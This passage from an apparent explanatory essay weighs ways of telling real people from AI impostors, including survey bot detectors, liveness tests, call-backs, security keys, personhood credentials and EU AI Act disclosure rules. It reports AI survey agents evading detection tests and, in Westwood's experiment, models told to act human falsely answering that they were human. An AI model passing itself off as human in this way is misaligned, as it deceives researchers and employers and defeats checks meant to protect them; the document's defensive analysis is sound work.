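A study that Prolific funded found even less AI. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's own detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The detector had caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of 124 completed by people. But the AI surveys came from only five systems, and Westwood points out that outsiders can't test the detector.

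These defences are weakest against an opponent who knows the tests. One expert in Zhang's study designed an agent with full knowledge of the survey, and none of the tests it faced caught it, though it did not attempt reCAPTCHA. The agent cost $6.23 per survey and each survey paid $1, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that fraudsters could not make money this way. That is reassuring for consumer research, but someone trying to influence an election poll doesn't need to make a profit. At that price, 52 responses would cost about $324, plus the cost of getting the accounts.

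Platforms can change the tests to make such an agent's work harder, and can compare a participant's answers and behaviour across the whole survey. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that text detectors did little better than chance on agents that played a complete person. Combining several traces of behaviour raised the average AUROC by 0.14 over the best detector.

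These tests may also exclude honest people. A blind participant's screen reader could read the hidden instructions aloud, and someone who dictates answers will have an unusual typing rhythm. A group of 211 people is too small to show how often this happens.

### Faces, memories and telephone calls

Employers and banks usually need to know which human they are dealing with. Many use a liveness test, in which software assesses whether the camera is pointed at a living face or at a photograph, mask or screen. Some tests require the person to turn their head, and others shine changing colours on the face. A second program then compares the face with an identity document.

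An impostor can hold a fake up to the camera or feed false video directly into the software. The second method, called injection, requires control of the device and a deepfake that responds in real time. In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested how well 82 programs detected nine types of physical fake. Some programs caught two or three types, but none caught all nine, and the test didn't cover injection.

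A company can make injection harder by accepting video only from phones that pass a check for altered software, but this excludes people with old phones. Bad lighting or a facial injury can also make a genuine applicant fail a liveness test. KnowBe4's false employee would probably have passed any such test, because he was a live person showing his own face.

Questions about shared knowledge, like the one that exposed the false Vigna at Ferrari, don't depend on appearance. But an impostor may find the answer in stolen emails. One who is chatting with the real person at the same time can also pass the question on and copy the reply.

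The questions need to be hard to guess and easy to remember. Google researchers reported in 2015 that a single guess would match an English-speaking user's favourite food almost 20% of the time. They also found that 40% of English-speaking American users couldn't recall the answers to their security questions when they needed them. If both figures applied to one question, a guesser would be only about twice as likely as the real user to answer incorrectly. A recent private conversation is a better source of questions, but only someone who took part in it can ask them.

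In a call-back, the employee checks the request through another channel by hanging up and ringing a number from the company's own records, never one in the suspicious message. To defeat this, an impostor has to change the records or take over the line, for example by persuading a telephone company to move the number to a new SIM card. Princeton researchers found in 2020 that all five American carriers they tested used identity checks that attackers could get round. Call-backs also delay honest people who are travelling or have changed their number, and a deaf colleague will need another way to confirm.

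### Keys and personhood credentials

Answering a secret question reveals the secret to whoever asked. Cryptographic keys avoid this. A person's device holds a private key and the company holds a matching public key. The company sends a random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the company checks the signature with the public key. Someone who records the exchange can't reuse it, because the next random number will be different.

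The signature from a modern login key also covers the website's address, so a signature made for a fake site won't work on the real one. In 2019 Google reported that codes sent by text message stopped 76% of targeted attempts to take over accounts, while physical security keys stopped all of them.

An attacker therefore has to steal and unlock the device, infect it, or get the company to register a new one. The last is often the easiest. In 2023 hackers reportedly got into the systems of MGM Resorts, a casino company, by phoning its help desk and posing as an employee. Stricter rules for replacing lost keys would stop more impostors but also lock out more people who really have lost theirs. Even a valid key shows only that the person who registered it, or software with access to it, approved something, and the impostor KnowBe4 hired would have been given a valid key.

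Keys identify a particular account, which is more information than a discussion forum needs. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing which one. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one credential. The design must also prevent websites from linking a person's activities, even if the websites share data with each other and the issuer.

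In one common design, the user's device chooses a secret number, s, and the issuer signs it without seeing it. For each website, the device calculates

pseudonym = H(s, website)

where H is a function that no one can feasibly reverse. The device also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the issuer signed s without revealing s or the signature. The same person always has the same pseudonym on one website, so the website can limit them to one account and enforce a ban. Two websites that compare their records see unrelated pseudonyms.

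The proposal relies on AI not yet being able to appear in person at an issuer's office or break modern cryptography. It mainly limits the number of false accounts someone can create. Someone who wants 1,000 false accounts needs 1,000 people's credentials, which would cost $30,000 if people lent theirs for $30 each. But a fraudster seeking a single payment of $500,000 needs only one credential, and a bank can't use an anonymous credential to check whether the caller is the customer.

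The largest deployment is World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It photographs people's irises and checks that each pattern is new to its records. It had verified more than ten million people by mid-2025. A less intrusive alternative is in development. Luis A. (2026) reports in *Cloudflare, Chrome, Firefox y Edge acabarán con los CAPTCHAs* that Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, is working with the makers of Chrome, Firefox and Edge on a standard for showing that a visit isn't malicious without giving up the visitor's privacy. That would suit a web where many honest visitors are AI agents acting for someone.

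### Privacy, exclusion and borrowed credentials

Critics worry about what issuers may do with the data they collect and about who has the power to deny someone a credential. Regulators in Spain and Hong Kong ordered World to stop collecting iris data in 2024. In 2025 Brazil's data protection authority barred it from paying people for scans, because the payment might keep them from consenting freely. A government that issues credentials could also deny them to its opponents, who would then be unable to post on any website that required one.

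The main technical answer to the privacy problem is the unlinkable pseudonym, which works only if websites don't also ask for a name. Having several issuers would reduce the power of each but would also weaken the limit on accounts per person. If five issuers each gave everyone a credential, 200 people could supply 1,000 accounts.

About 850 million people have no official identity document, by the World Bank's estimate, and many more have no suitable phone. Issuers can offer them other ways to qualify, such as an interview or a community member who vouches for the applicant. Each needs to be about as hard to cheat as the standard method, or impostors will use it.

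Selling and lending credentials are the hardest problems to prevent, because the lender is a real person who cooperates. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people buy and sell Mechanical Turk identities. Designers can lock a credential to one device, make it expire, or ask for a new face scan from time to time. A lender can still hand over the phone or repeat the scan for a fee, but this takes effort each time. The one-account limit also discourages lending, because the lender loses access to a website if the borrower gets banned there.

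None of this stops people from letting an AI use their own accounts. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, describe the people behind survey agents as participants trying to earn a few dollars. A credential would correctly confirm that each of them is a real and unique person. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific, which advertises "100% human, ID-checked participants". On a page with an open question, 45% of the study's participants copied or pasted text. Some may have had innocent reasons, but the identity check couldn't show who wrote the answers.

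### Making AI identify itself

Lawmakers have also tried requiring disclosure of AI use. Since 2019, California has prohibited deceiving people about a bot's artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. The European Union's rules are much broader. Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* explains that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains four obligations, which cover interactive AI, synthetic content, deepfakes, and systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data.

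Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026 (Morgan Lewis, *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules*, 2026). Companies that provide chatbots and similar systems must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from context (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). AI-generated content must also carry a machine-readable mark, which providers of certain systems already on the market had until 2 December to add. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's guidelines on the rules are not binding.

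A company with a reputation and European customers has good reason to comply with European AI rules, but a fraudster already risks prison and can run an open model that no provider supervises. An applicant who reads a chatbot's answers aloud probably falls outside the rule on interactive AI, because the interviewer is talking to a human.

In survey experiments, whether an AI reveals itself can depend heavily on the operator's instructions. *A Penny for Your Prompts* tested browser agents from three companies, and they often admitted to being AI and refused surveys meant for people. Westwood told his agent to behave like a human, then asked it to type 17 if it was human and the first digits of pi if it was a language model. It typed 17 every time, and so did seven of nine other models.

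Disclosure by honest operators still helps, because it removes harmless AI assistants from the group that has to be judged. Suppose a company hears from 790 people, 200 honest AI assistants and 10 AI impersonators. If the assistants identify themselves, the share of AI among the correspondents left to judge falls from 21% to about 1%. A judge as good as Russell's experts would then be right about only 23% of the correspondents they flagged, down from 86%. But most of the earlier flags would have caught harmless assistants, while a correct flag after disclosure would mean that someone had broken the disclosure rule.

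### Deciding whom to check

Thorough checks take time, so a company that can't check everyone has to choose whom to check. Suppose 20 of 1,000 applicants are impostors and an employer can check 100 applicants. Choosing the 100 at random would find two impostors on average. A judge with a d' of 1.68, like the even-handed judge in the first section, would find about 13 by choosing the 100 most suspicious. The other 87 or so would be real applicants who had to prove who they are, but no one would lose the job because of the judge's impression.

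The judge would never check the seven impostors who looked ordinary, so the employer could keep some of the 100 checks for randomly chosen applicants. Random checks would find fewer impostors, but they would show roughly how common impostors are and whether the judge has started to miss a new kind. For payments large enough to justify a call-back every time, the company should make the call even if nobody is suspicious.

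Judgement also matters when someone fails a check. A person who has lost a phone and a thief who has stolen one may tell the help desk the same story. Staff can arrange another check, such as a visit to an office or a call to the person's manager, without deciding whether the caller sounds sincere.

Technical checks are worst at establishing whether someone is acting freely. A bank customer may hold the right key and pass every identity test while a scammer on another line tells them what to do. A cashier who notices that the customer keeps stopping to listen to an earpiece can ask about the payment in private and delay it if the explanation makes no sense.
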